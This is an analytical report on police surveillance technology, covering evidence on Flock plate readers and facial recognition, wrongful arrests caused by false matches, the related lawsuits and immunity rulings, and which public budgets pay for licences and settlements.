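Figures from Raleigh, North Carolina, are more favourable. City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* reports that Flock costs about $75,000 a year and helped clear 244 cases between January 2025 and mid-July 2026. That is about $470 in fees per case. The city also says Flock helped police recover almost $1.8 million in stolen property, around 15 times the fees for the period. But it acknowledges that some or all of its answers came from Flock, and it does not estimate how much of the property would have been recovered anyway.

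### Whether the search solved the case

One of Woodburn's success stories shows how hard it can be to judge how much credit a tool deserves. A driver crashed into another vehicle and left. Officers used the victim's description to find the car and driver at an apartment complex, but he drove off again and crashed into a tree farm. Meanwhile, officers at the scene of the first crash found the car and its plate in Flock. The plate matched the car at the tree farm, and the registration confirmed the driver's identity.

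The department counts this as a case that Flock helped clear by arrest. The search linked the car to the first crash, which may have strengthened the case. But police had already found the driver once and had his abandoned car, so they could have read the plate and looked up the registration without Flock. The man who had evaded arrest for six months is a much better example of what the cameras added.

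Detectives are more likely to search licence plate reader records when a witness has seen a vehicle, and those cases are easier to solve anyway. Comparing cases with and without a search would therefore exaggerate the benefit, even if officers recorded every result perfectly.

In a fair test, police would choose at random which areas get cameras first, and researchers would compare clearance rates for all similar crimes there with those in areas still waiting. A department that already has cameras could instead take less urgent cases in which a search might help, allow an immediate search in half of them and make detectives wait a week in the rest. Researchers would then compare how many cases police had solved in each group after a month, including cases in which the search found nothing.

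Either test would need about 7,500 car thefts in each group to reliably detect an increase in the clearance rate from 8.2% to 9.5%. Few departments have that many, which is a good reason for departments to run a trial together.

Falling crime cannot replace this comparison. Reported felonies in Woodburn were 16% lower in March to October 2025 than in the same months of 2024. They were 24% lower in the other four months, when the city had no working cameras most of the time. The department says it does not know what caused the fall.

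### Flock's claim about the share of crime it solves

In early 2024, Flock Safety announced that its technology was helping to solve 10% of reported crime in the United States. In a survey between April and June 2023, the company had asked customers how many crimes they had solved with its cameras. It combined 123 of the responses with FBI data and used regression, a statistical method, to estimate which factors were associated with higher clearance rates. Flock then applied the results to all its customers, which gave an estimate of more than 700,000 solved crimes a year.

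That method cannot measure how many of those crimes police would have solved without the cameras. The customers who responded may also have been more enthusiastic or kept better records than the rest. Columbia law professor Jeffrey Fagan told Forbes, "I doubt that this would survive peer review", and five other academics criticised the study or the way Flock used it.

Techdirt's *Studies Show Flock’s ALPRs Reduce Crime… So Long As Flock Controls* quotes Flock as saying that, in the study, one extra camera per officer was associated with a 9.1% increase in the clearance rate. This finding is of little help in deciding whether to buy more cameras. A department with 100 officers would need 100 more, which would cost about $300,000 a year at the price assumed for Woodburn. The result is also only a correlation, and departments that can afford so many cameras may have more detectives too.

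According to the security industry publication IPVM, both listed authors worked for Flock, and the paper acknowledged two academics as consultants. One of them, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, said in 404 Media's *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime* that he "would have done things much differently". He had changed his plans for later research because police records were too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis. Techdirt reports that Flock brought the academics in late and afterwards recommended police departments for them to study.

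Flock Safety now claims, in *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026), that its technology assisted in 20% of the cases that police cleared in its customers' areas in 2025. Nearly 700 agencies answered its survey, but the 20% comes from the 307 that estimated a percentage. The company matched their answers to FBI data and gave more weight to places with more crime. This keeps small departments from dominating the average, but it doesn't make the departments' estimates more accurate.

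The new figure suggests that the earlier claim of 10% of reported US crime, made when the network was smaller, was much too high. Flock says its customers' areas account for a little over 40% of US crime, so 20% of their cleared cases would be roughly 8% of cleared cases nationally, if clearance rates are similar elsewhere. Most reported crimes go unsolved, as Flock notes, so that is no more than about 4% of reported crime. This estimate excludes help that customers gave other agencies.

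### Studies that compare police agencies

The best evidence on fixed plate readers is a 2026 working paper by the criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, who summarise it in City Journal. They compared 216 agencies that had activated cameras at different times with about 1,800 agencies serving populations of similar size. In the year after activation, vehicle theft fell by about 11% relative to the comparison agencies. Other property crime did not fall by a similar amount, so a general drop in crime is a less likely explanation.

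Clearances of vehicle thefts rose by about 16%, but the increase began in the last few months before the cameras were activated. Mourtgos and Adams suggest that departments often buy cameras as part of a wider effort against car theft, so the cameras can't account for the whole increase. The same effort might explain some of the fall in theft. Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) says the company supplied the installation data but did not fund the research or influence the results.

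In a city with 1,000 car thefts a year and the national clearance rate, these estimates would mean about 110 fewer thefts and no more than 13 extra cleared cases. The prevented thefts are a better argument for buying the cameras than the solved cases. If the city paid $150,000 a year for 50 cameras, each prevented theft would cost about $1,400, compared with an average value of about $4,400 for the stolen cars Woodburn recovered. This argument is weaker if thieves moved to places without cameras, or if the estimate includes the effects of other police work.

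Mourtgos and Adams found no detectable increase in the share of stolen vehicles that police returned, but the typical recovery was about six hours sooner. By contrast, 42% of the agencies that answered Flock's survey said its technology was involved in recovering at least half of their stolen vehicles. The results may differ because an alert can be involved in finding a car that its owner or another officer would soon have found anyway. Some agencies may also have overestimated.

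Earlier research suggests that licence plate readers help investigations modestly. Christopher Koper and Cynthia Lum studied a city that had installed nearly 100 fixed readers. Police cleared more car thefts and robberies afterwards, especially where the readers were concentrated, but the improvements were not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for other factors. CEBCP's *LPR Deployment in the Field* calls the evidence "tentative". Two older randomised trials tested readers on patrol cars. One found no detectable effect on car theft, and the other led to more arrests and recoveries without reducing theft, according to City Journal. Because those readers were mobile, the results are of little use for judging fixed ones.

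Atlanta has linked more than 28,000 cameras, but the city's clearance rates have not improved, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026). This casts doubt on claims of a large effect, though the rates might have fallen without the cameras. The available comparisons between agencies are more useful evidence.

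### Facial recognition and violent crime

The most favourable study of facial recognition is *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* by Johnson and colleagues (2024). Using data on 268 US cities from 1997 to 2020, they compared changes in crime after cities adopted the technology with changes elsewhere over the same period. Adoption was associated with lower rates of felony violence and homicide, and the reductions were larger in cities that adopted early. They found no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent crimes.

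This design is better than comparing cities in a single year because it accounts for lasting differences between them. But a city that buys facial recognition may hire more detectives or reorganise its homicide unit at the same time. The study also measures citywide crime and doesn't track whether searches lead to arrests, so it can't show how many cases the software solved.

Detroit police probably used facial recognition too rarely for it to have had a large effect on violent crime. They used it nine times in 2025, down 91% from 2023, according to BridgeDetroit. That implies about 100 searches in 2023, in a city with thousands of violent crimes a year. Even if every search had solved a case, the effect on violent crime would probably have been small, unless the people arrested were responsible for many crimes. Cities that search more often could see larger effects.

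Detroit's rules limit facial recognition searches to suspected violent crimes and home invasions. Biometric Update reports that three of the nine searches in 2025 concerned murders, three aggravated assaults and two robberies. A correct lead in crimes like these could easily be worth thousands of dollars. However, the department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how often facial recognition has led to an arrest or conviction, though with so few searches it could record each result by hand.

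Evidence is mixed on whether police use of facial recognition widens the racial gap in arrests. Johnson, Johnson and McCurdy (2022) compared 1,136 US cities in 2016 and found that its use was associated with higher arrest rates for Black people, lower rates for White people and a wider gap between them. The 2024 study, which has a stronger design because it followed cities over time, found no such effect. But it covered only arrests for violent crimes, so it doesn't rule out a wider gap in arrests for other offences.

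### Searching for suspicious journeys

Police normally search plate records because they already have a crime, a vehicle or a suspect. Newer software can look for journeys that resemble those of criminals and suggest whom to investigate.

Wilding and Hymas report in *Police given AI tech to track ‘suspicious’ car journeys* that British police are testing a tool called "find and profile". Britain's plate cameras record more than 100 million vehicle locations a day. The tool applies machine learning to some of these records to find vehicles that may be linked to "county lines", in which gangs move drugs across the country. Three of the nine regional organised crime units in England and Wales have it, and police documents describe plans for a national rollout and possible use against other crimes. Police leaders call it a small, exploratory pilot that uses a very small subset of the data and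 isn't part of the national plate-reader service.

In the United States, Flock is developing a police search product, OS Investigate. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* (2026) describes how WIRED reporters reconstructed it from files exposed through the company's login pages. Fourteen of its ready-made searches need no plate, name or physical description. One finds vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days, which could help identify a shoplifting crew but would also find delivery drivers and ordinary shoppers. Flock says it is still developing the product with a small group of police partners and may change it.

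Police already appear to be acting on travel patterns. Greenwood (2026), in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*, recounts an ACLU report about Grace Knowles, a Virginia driver stopped on the way from Louisiana to Florida in 2025. She said the officer first told her that she had spent too long in the left lane, then that a scan of her plate had revealed "suspicious travel patterns".

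These searches can go back only as far as Flock keeps plate records. In August 2026 Flock announced a shorter default of seven days, but another OS Investigate search looks back over 14 days to find possible witnesses. Keeping records longer would make such searches more useful and help a detective who first hears about a suspect's car on the eighth day, but it would also leave more information about innocent drivers open to misuse.

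Checking a suspicious journey takes far longer than checking a plate match. An officer can check a match by rereading the plate in the photograph, but to find out why somebody drove from Liverpool to Carlisle three times in a week, police have to investigate the driver.

Suppose a region has two million vehicles, of which gangs use 1,000 to move drugs (all figures here are invented). The software flags half of the gang vehicles and one in every 1,000 of the rest, producing 500 correct alerts and about 2,000 false ones. If each alert takes five hours to check at £40 an hour, checking them all costs about £500,000, or £1,000 per correct alert. That could be good value against serious drug gangs. If the software instead flags one in 100 ordinary vehicles, the cost rises to about £8,200 per correct alert, and police have to investigate roughly 20,000 innocent drivers. Neither the police nor the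 Home Office gave an error rate in their statements to Wilding and Hymas.

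## Wrongful arrests and stops and what the lawsuits have cost

When a face or license plate match is wrong, someone usually notices and police lose only a little time. But in some cases nobody noticed, and officers jailed an innocent person or held a family at gunpoint. The yearly account includes the resulting lawsuits in the expected cost of claims, which depends heavily on what police do before they act on a match.

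### How a wrong face match becomes an arrest

A man tried to lure a child at a fast-food restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. The officer who responded watched the security footage but photographed the screen with a phone instead of taking a copy, according to the lawsuit described in Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). In the photographs, the suspect's face was blurry, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

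An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran images through facial recognition software. The software matched them to Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers, and a restaurant worker then picked his photo out of a line-up. Police obtained a warrant using only the match and that identification, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*. They arrested Dillon in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges more than two months later, after his lawyer produced evidence that he had been at work.

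Poor images were a problem in other cases too. Detroit police looking for a watch thief searched with poorly lit footage of a man whose hat hid his face, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) for Robert Williams, whom they wrongly arrested. In a North Dakota bank fraud case, the search image came from a fake ID the suspect had used. The photo on a fake ID may not show the person carrying it, so even an accurate match can lead police to the wrong person.

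The next mistake is to treat the software's similarity score as the probability that two faces belong to the same person. A sergeant told investigators that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features", according to Hoodline's *AI mix up in Jacksonville Beach slaps Pinellas sheriff with wrong arrest* (2026). Dillon's lawyers say the lead detective treated this as near-certain identification. Suppose a database holds 10 million faces and one in a million unrelated faces would score 93% or more. A search would return about ten innocent people. Even if the offender were also in the database, each candidate would have about a one-in-eleven chance of being the right person.

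A person then has to narrow the software's list of candidates. When Detroit police searched for a woman involved in a carjacking in 2023, the software returned 73 candidates. An investigator chose one, Porcha Woodruff, and a second analyst and a manager approved the choice. The later court record contains no explanation of how the investigator chose her. All three agreed on the wrong woman, so a second opinion is a weak safeguard if the reviewer already knows the first person's choice.

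When a face search returns the wrong person, a photo line-up can seem to confirm the error independently. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose a detective thinks there is a 20% chance that a candidate is the offender. If a witness would pick the real offender 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 5% of the time, a pick raises that chance to 75%. But a face search returns lookalikes, and if the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, the same pick raises the chance only to 27%. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler link tainted line-ups to at least seven wrongful arrests.

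Ordinary police work would have cleared several of these people. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in 2025 even though he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. The suspect was an Amazon delivery driver, but police did not contact Amazon, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*. New Jersey police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

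A magistrate is usually the last check before an arrest, and can judge only the evidence that police present. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* lists facts that officers left out of their warrant application. The suspect was a regular at the restaurant, but Dillon lived five hours away and had told police he had never been to the city. Officers had also searched plate-reader records and found no sign of his car near the restaurant.

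A wrongful arrest can take time to undo, even after police realise their mistake. The Detroit detective saw at once that Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, was not the woman in the video. She told her supervisor and the magistrate, but neither cancelled the warrant, and she could not reach the prosecutor until the next morning. Woodruff went home on bond the evening of her arrest, but the charges remained for 19 days.

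The times below are rough estimates for a simple case:

| Step | Check that could stop the error | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Poor image | Copy the original video and refuse to search with a bad still | 30 minutes |
| Ranked candidates | Have a second examiner compare the faces without knowing the first one's choice | 30 minutes |
| Line-up | Compare height, build and tattoos before showing a witness the photo | 20 minutes |
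| No corroboration | Visit the person or call an employer to check where they were | 90 minutes |
| Warrant | Tell the magistrate about the search, the image and any contrary evidence | 15 minutes |
| After the arrest | Call a prosecutor who can withdraw the case | 15 minutes |

All six take a total of 200 minutes, which costs $200 at $60 an hour. Bank or phone records may take days to arrive, but little of that is staff time.

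A police department can make these mistakes even if it owns no facial recognition software. In Maryland, three departments relied on a match that a bank investigator had obtained by sending a suspect's picture to an email list. Somebody on the list ran a search and named Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland. She spent six months in jail. Yu and Wessler write that the investigator did not tell police who had run the search or how, though a detective can ask that in a phone call.

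### How a plate alert stops the wrong car

Officers may have less time to check a license plate alert, because they may already be behind the car when the alert arrives. In San Francisco in 2009, a license plate reader misread one digit of Denise Green's plate. Officers stopped her at gunpoint and handcuffed her, although the stolen vehicle was a truck and she was driving a Lexus.

In 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, mistook Brittney Gilliam's SUV for a stolen vehicle because its Colorado plate had the same number as a stolen motorcycle's Montana plate. Officers drew their guns and made Gilliam and four girls, the youngest aged six, lie face down on the ground.

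Deputies in Contra Costa County, California, made a similar stop in 2018 because a stolen-car list was out of date. They held Brian Hofer and his brother at gunpoint in a rental car that was still on the list, although police had already recovered it after an earlier theft.

An officer can reread the plate in the photograph in about ten seconds, which would have caught the San Francisco error. Comparing the vehicle's state and type with the stolen-car record takes perhaps 20 seconds more and would have caught the Aurora error. Police have to ask the agency that entered a record whether it is still valid, and FBI rules give that agency ten minutes to answer an urgent request. Ten minutes of two officers' time costs about $20. If they can't wait, they can at least consider the uncertainty when deciding whether to draw their guns.

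A correct plate match can also lead to a legal claim that better cameras would not prevent. Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) reports a federal ruling that police violated a driver's rights by searching plate records without a warrant.

### What a person has to prove in court

Section 1983 is a US federal law that lets people sue state and local officials for violating their constitutional rights. Someone suing over a false arrest must show that police lacked probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the person had committed a crime. Probable cause requires more than suspicion but much less than the proof needed for a conviction, so an arrest can be legal even if the person is innocent.

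A warrant usually protects the officer who obtained it. To get around that protection, the person suing must show that the officer made a false statement or left something out deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth, not just carelessly. The court also corrects the warrant application, and the challenge fails if the corrected version would still have established probable cause.

Officers can also claim qualified immunity, which shields them from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. This usually means that an earlier case with similar facts had found such conduct unconstitutional. Supporters say officers should not have to pay for breaking a rule that nobody had made clear to them. Critics reply that courts can keep dismissing cases for lack of a precedent without ever setting one. Cushing's *Qualified immunity* quotes federal appeals judge Don Willett, who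 called this "Section 1983 meets Catch-22".

### Why Woodruff lost and a Kentucky man's case continues

Woodruff sued over her arrest, but on 5 August 2025 Judge Judith Levy of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled for the detective, LaShauntia Oliver, without a trial. Levy gives her reasons in the *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

Woodruff argued that a 15-minute drive to her house would have shown Oliver that she was heavily pregnant. Levy replied that a court can judge a warrant only on what the application contained, and that Woodruff had cited no law requiring Oliver, who knew of no evidence of innocence, to investigate further. Oliver had seen a criminal record mentioning a tattoo on Woodruff's upper right arm, but had seen no tattoo on the woman in the video. Levy thought it might have been negligent to leave this out of the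 application, but found the omission neither reckless nor important enough to undermine the warrant.

Levy did not decide whether facial recognition had tainted the line-up. The ACLU had made that argument in a supporting brief, and Levy took it seriously, but Woodruff's side had told the court it was not adopting the argument. In a footnote, Levy added that Oliver would probably have had immunity anyway, because nobody had cited an earlier case that would have warned her.

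The city of Detroit had left the case by agreement in November 2024, so Levy did not rule on its responsibility. Woodruff's lawyer said that Detroit had offered to settle before the ruling and that he planned to appeal, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

In November 2026, another federal judge ruled differently in a case from Florence, Kentucky. Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, and accused him of relying only on a facial recognition match.

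Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and that Kilmer did not have immunity at this stage, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Meredith saw "good reason" to think a magistrate would have refused the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

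The ruling does not mean that Osorio has won, because at this stage a judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The ruling also leaves open what happens when a witness picks the person out of a line-up as well, as in Woodruff's case. A department that relies on both a match and a line-up therefore still has a reasonable defence in court, even though the line-up may add little evidence.

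Meredith's decision does not bind other judges, but it may make it harder for officers to claim immunity. Kentucky and Michigan are in the same federal appeals circuit, and Levy noted that courts there can consider one another's decisions when deciding whether the law was clear. An officer there who makes an arrest on an uncorroborated match has now had more warning than Oliver did.

### When the city is liable

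A city cannot claim qualified immunity, but it is not automatically liable for its officers' mistakes. Under the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in Monell v. Department of Social Services, the person suing must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. Poor training can count if the city showed "deliberate indifference", meaning its leaders knew officers were likely to violate people's rights without better training and did nothing. The person suing usually has to prove this with a pattern of similar violations, which is difficult in a city's first known case.

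The Reno police department's liability for arresting Jason Killinger depends on how it trained its officers. They arrested him at the Peppermill casino in September 2023 after the casino's facial recognition system wrongly matched him to another man. Killinger had identification in his own name, and fingerprints taken at the jail eventually confirmed who he was. Burt (2026), in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*, reports that the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, are supporting his case. In *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (2026), Burt writes that the case raises questions about how police should treat matches from private security systems. Even a department that has never bought facial recognition software may need to train officers to handle these matches.

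Angela Lipps makes a similar argument against Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the search on the fake ID and found her social media photo. Fargo detective Lucas Heck then requested a warrant. Police arrested Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025, and she spent almost six months in custody, until Christmas Eve. She says she had never been to North Dakota and that her build, features and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the surveillance video. Bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes.

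Lipps accuses the Fargo police of failing to train and supervise officers who use facial recognition. She is suing for $10 million, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). The police deny wrongdoing, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026). For part of her time in the Tennessee jail, Lipps also faced unrelated allegations that she had broken probation there, so the city may argue that the match did not cause all of her detention.

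Florence's written policy treats facial recognition as a source of leads only. This makes it harder to blame the city's policy for Osorio's arrest, but it also supports his claim that Kilmer, the officer, should have known to look for more evidence. If a city's officers repeatedly ignore a good policy, however, their behaviour may itself amount to a custom for which the city is liable.

### What the resolved cases cost

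| Case | Error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit | Wrong face match | $300,000 settlement in 2024 and new limits on arrest warrants |
| Nijeer Parks, Woodbridge, New Jersey | Wrong face match | Settlement, reportedly $300,000 |
| Randal Quran Reid, Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | Wrong face match | Settlement, reportedly $200,000 |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit | Wrong face match | Detective won in 2025, no damages |
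| Denise Green, San Francisco | Misread plate | $495,000 settlement in 2015 |
| Brittney Gilliam and four girls, Aurora | Plate from another state | $1.9 million settlement in 2024 |
| Four residents, Pasco County, Florida | Harassment under a prediction programme | $105,000 settlement in 2024 and an admission that the sheriff's office violated their rights |

The figure for Parks is the least certain. It comes from *AI facial recognition wrongful arrests* by Humanoid Liability, a website about legal responsibility for AI and robots, not from a court or the town.

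These amounts do not rise steadily with time in custody. Williams spent about 30 hours in jail and Parks about ten days, yet they reportedly received the same amount. Gilliam and the girls were not jailed, but their settlement was more than six times as large. It covered five people, and widely seen video showed children crying on the ground while police stood over them. How officers carry out a stop may affect the cost of a plate-reader claim more than the misreading does.

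In Pasco County, deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people with high scores and cited some families for minor matters such as long grass. The case did not depend on a false match, and more accurate scores would not have made the deputies' conduct lawful. The settlement was small, but the admission could help other residents who want to sue.

Under the Detroit agreement, police can no longer ask for an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has since put a similar rule into state law, and a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

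The six checks on a face match would cost very little compared with these settlements. A department that runs 100 face searches a year, about as many as Detroit seems to have run in 2023, could do all six checks on every search for about $20,000 a year. Preventing one $300,000 settlement every 15 years would cover that, and Detroit made three known wrongful arrests between July 2019 and February 2023. The actual cost would be lower because most searches never get as far as a warrant.

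The settlement amounts leave out the cost of defence lawyers, officers' time in depositions and the original investigation, which may have to start again. They are also a poor measure of the losses of people who never recover any money. Payne (2026) reports in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* that a father in Jacksonville lost his freedom and $45,000 after police wrongly identified him. Because the $45,000 was his own loss rather than a settlement, an account limited to public money omits it.

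### How many wrongful arrests there have been

At least 16 people in the United States are publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested after false face matches. Yu and Wessler had listed 14 by April 2026, not including Osorio or the Jacksonville father, whom Payne calls "Nick". The ACLU counted at least 15 in June.

Other counts are lower. The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) repeated a Washington Post figure of at least eight in January 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gave at least nine as of March 2026, although the ACLU could name more by then. The counts probably differ partly because each group requires a different amount of evidence.

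The 14 arrests on the ACLU list took place between 2019 and 2025, with one to three in each year. These dates do not clearly show that the problem is accelerating, even though the list has grown. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in 2021, but her case was not added to the list until 2026, so more arrests from recent years may still come to light.

There are several reasons to think the list is incomplete:

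- Police may not tell the court or the defendant that they used facial recognition. Yu and Wessler say this happened to Kimberlee Williams.
- A prosecutor may drop a weak case before anyone asks how police found the suspect.
- A judge may order police to erase the record, as one did for "Nick". This helps the innocent person but makes the error harder to find.
- An innocent person may plead guilty to get out of jail, and the case then looks like a success.

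A New York case may be missing from the count. The Legal Aid Society, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, knows of a man whom police identified with facial recognition in 2022 and held for a month before his case was dismissed. It warns that there may be others. An older ACLU article, *The Untold Number of People Implicated in Crimes They Didn’t Commit*, estimated that at least a quarter of US police agencies had access to a face recognition system. Sixteen cases would be very few for so many agencies if the count were nearly complete.

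Nobody can calculate an error rate from the list without knowing the number of searches, or use it to measure racial differences precisely. But most of the people on it are Black, and tests have found higher false match rates for people of colour, women, and younger and older people.

### Whether the software is to blame

Police usually reply that the software only supplied a lead and that officers broke policy by treating it as proof. A New York police spokesman disputed that the department had made any false arrests based on facial recognition matches. In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) also blames officers who treat candidate matches as probable cause instead of investigating them. The Federation of American Scientists attributes such errors to people as much as to machines.

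Every known wrongful arrest involving facial recognition required a person to act on the match, and most of the checks that police missed did not need better software. Witnesses also misidentified people long before police had facial recognition. If a careful search replaces a weaker way of finding suspects, it could reduce the total number of wrongful arrests, though nobody has measured whether it does.

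But the argument fits some cases better than others. Florence had a rule against relying on a match alone, and Osorio says Kilmer ignored it. In Woodruff's case, the procedure itself was partly at fault. A second analyst, a manager, a police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate each approved a step in the process, and after her arrest Detroit banned arrest warrants based only on a match and a line-up.

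The software also influences the people who are supposed to check its matches, because it gives detectives a name they would not otherwise have had. Detroit's police chief acknowledged in 2023 that putting a lookalike suggested by the software into a line-up can taint the line-up. Telling officers that a match is only a lead does not remove that effect.

A department deciding whether to buy facial recognition software faces much the same cost whoever is at fault for a wrongful arrest. If officers predictably skip the checks, the resulting claims are part of the cost of using the software. Requiring prosecutors to reject any warrant request without independent evidence would probably work better than adding another warning to the search results, because someone outside the investigation would enforce the rule.

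## Who pays for the licence, the staff time and the settlements

A police department can benefit from a tool that costs the public more than it is worth, because the department rarely pays the full cost. Suppose a tool brings benefits worth $80,000 a year and costs $100,000 (invented figures):

| Cost | Yearly amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | $40,000 | A state grant |
| Checking alerts | $40,000 | The police budget, through salaries it already pays |
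| Expected claims | $20,000 | The city's general fund |

The public loses $20,000 a year, but police spending does not rise. A chief who compares the tool's benefits with the department's extra spending will therefore want to keep it. If the grant covers only this kind of equipment, cancelling the licence would not free up money for another analyst.

### Whose money buys the licence

Bloomington, Indiana, shows how many budgets can contribute to one vendor's bill. The Bloomington Commission on Sustainability and Resilience's *Meeting Packet Addendum* (2026) contains the city's contracts with Flock Safety, the plate-reader company, and a list of its payments. Between July 2024 and January 2026, the city paid Flock about $237,000:

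| Source of money | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Local income tax for economic development | $131,530 | 56% |
| General fund | $78,300 | 33% |
| Seized assets | $15,000 | 6% |
| Local income tax for public safety | $12,000 | 5% |

The economic-development money bought mobile camera trailers, which the police run and the city's housing department pays for. The seized-asset money came from a federal programme that gives local police a share of property taken in joint investigations. All of this is public money, but less than half came out of police spending.

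Departments can also use federal or state grants, or money from police foundations, charities that raise private donations for the police. Some vendors offer free trials. PredPol invited San Francisco's police to try its crime-forecasting software early on, according to Techdirt's *'Predictive Policing' Company Uses Bad Stats, Contractually-Obligated Shills To Tout Unproven 'Successes'* (2013). The department still had not signed a contract by late 2013, partly because of doubts about whether the software worked. A free trial removes the licence fee but still takes staff time, and a department that has trained its officers may find it easier to keep the product than to give it up.

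Bloomington's first contract, for ten plate readers, came to $66,500 over two years after a $90,000 discount. That implies a full price of $7,500 per camera per year, but the city paid $3,000. Lexington and Berkeley also paid far less than $7,500, so the full price looks more like a sales device than a price cities pay.

### Costs and results that nobody records

The time staff spend checking a tool's output doesn't appear on an invoice, and if officers already on patrol do the checking, it doesn't appear in overtime pay either. A department can find the cost only by recording the hours. A council that sees only the licence fee may think the tool is much cheaper than it is.

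Departments often don't measure the benefits either. MuckRock, a US organisation that helps people request public records, asked more than 50 agencies known to have used predictive policing software about their training and use of it. Some of those that replied sent contracts, training materials or scientific papers by PredPol's makers. *Policing by algorithm* (Lipton, 2020) reports that none could supply a study validating the software. Harris's *Effectiveness of PredPol predictive policing systems (Fresno Police Department)* is a similar request to police in Fresno, California, for evidence of value for money or return on investment.

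Some agencies never replied and may have tested their software. Small departments also have good reason to rely on research from elsewhere. San Pablo, California, for example, has fewer than 40,000 people and probably too few crimes for a useful trial. Los Angeles had enough crime for a trial, but its police used data-driven policing for nearly eight years before announcing, in late 2019, that they would start measuring its effectiveness.

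Captain Brian Bubar of San Pablo told Lipton that he first heard of PredPol when his chief announced at a briefing that it would reduce crime. The department had no dedicated IT staff and nobody to train sergeants to use the software. PredPol also asked its customers to hold press conferences and publicise their successes, according to WNYC Studios' *Data Cop Out*. Chiefs who publicly praised the software would then have less reason to look for evidence that it had failed.

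### Which budget pays a settlement

Police officers almost never pay when someone wins a case against them. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, found that officers personally paid roughly $150,000 of the more than $735 million awarded over six years, or 0.02%. She later examined where the rest came from in 100 cities, counties and states for *How Governments Pay* (2016).

Half of the police agencies in Schwartz's study contributed something towards lawsuits or insurance premiums, more than most scholars had assumed. But these contributions don't always reduce the money available for policing. Schwartz obtained details from 17 of the 19 agencies that paid at least some settlements from their own budgets. Seven received a separate sum for lawsuits from their government, which also covered any overspending. Some of those seven could not keep what they saved, so they gained nothing from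 avoiding a lawsuit. The other ten reported real effects on their budgets.

Some cities regularly set aside much less than they needed:

| City | Average yearly amount set aside | Average yearly cost of police lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | $16.5 million | More than $52 million |
| Boston | $1.3 million | About three times as much |
| Columbus, Ohio | $225,000 | More than $475,000 |

A Chicago police spokesman told Schwartz that lawsuits did not force the department to cut overtime or equipment. The city made cuts elsewhere. One of its former lawyers recalled that higher police payouts left less money to screen poor children for lead poisoning.

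These figures are more than a decade old, and some cities may have changed their rules since. There is a reasonable case for paying settlements from outside the police budget, because taking a large one out of patrol spending could leave residents less safe. But a department can then save money by skipping a check, while the city pays for any mistake that results.

### An example of expected liability

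Suppose a city's detectives run 100 face searches a year and one search in 500 leads to a wrongful arrest. Each wrongful arrest costs the city $100,000 in legal fees, and half end in a $300,000 settlement, the amount Detroit paid Robert Williams. The other figures are invented.

expected liability = 100 × 1/500 × ($100,000 + 1/2 × $300,000) = $50,000 a year

The six checks on a face match would take about $20,000 of detectives' time a year. If they prevented 80% of wrongful arrests, they would save the city $40,000. But if the general fund pays for lawsuits, the police department bears the cost of the checks and gets none of that saving.

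Settlements are also rare and slow. These assumptions imply one settlement every ten years, so a chief who serves for four years has about a two-in-three chance of seeing none. Aurora settled the Gilliam case four years after officers stopped the family, and San Francisco took six years to settle with Denise Green.

Even when a settlement does arrive, a large city may barely notice it. The Legal Aid Society's *NYPD Misconduct Lawsuits Have Cost Taxpayers $53M Already This Year* (2026) gives a total for New York that covers only part of the year:

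| Comparison | Size of a $300,000 settlement |
|---|---|
| Bloomington's yearly plate-reader fees, $36,500 | About eight times as large |
| New York's yearly ShotSpotter fees, $7.3 million | 4% |
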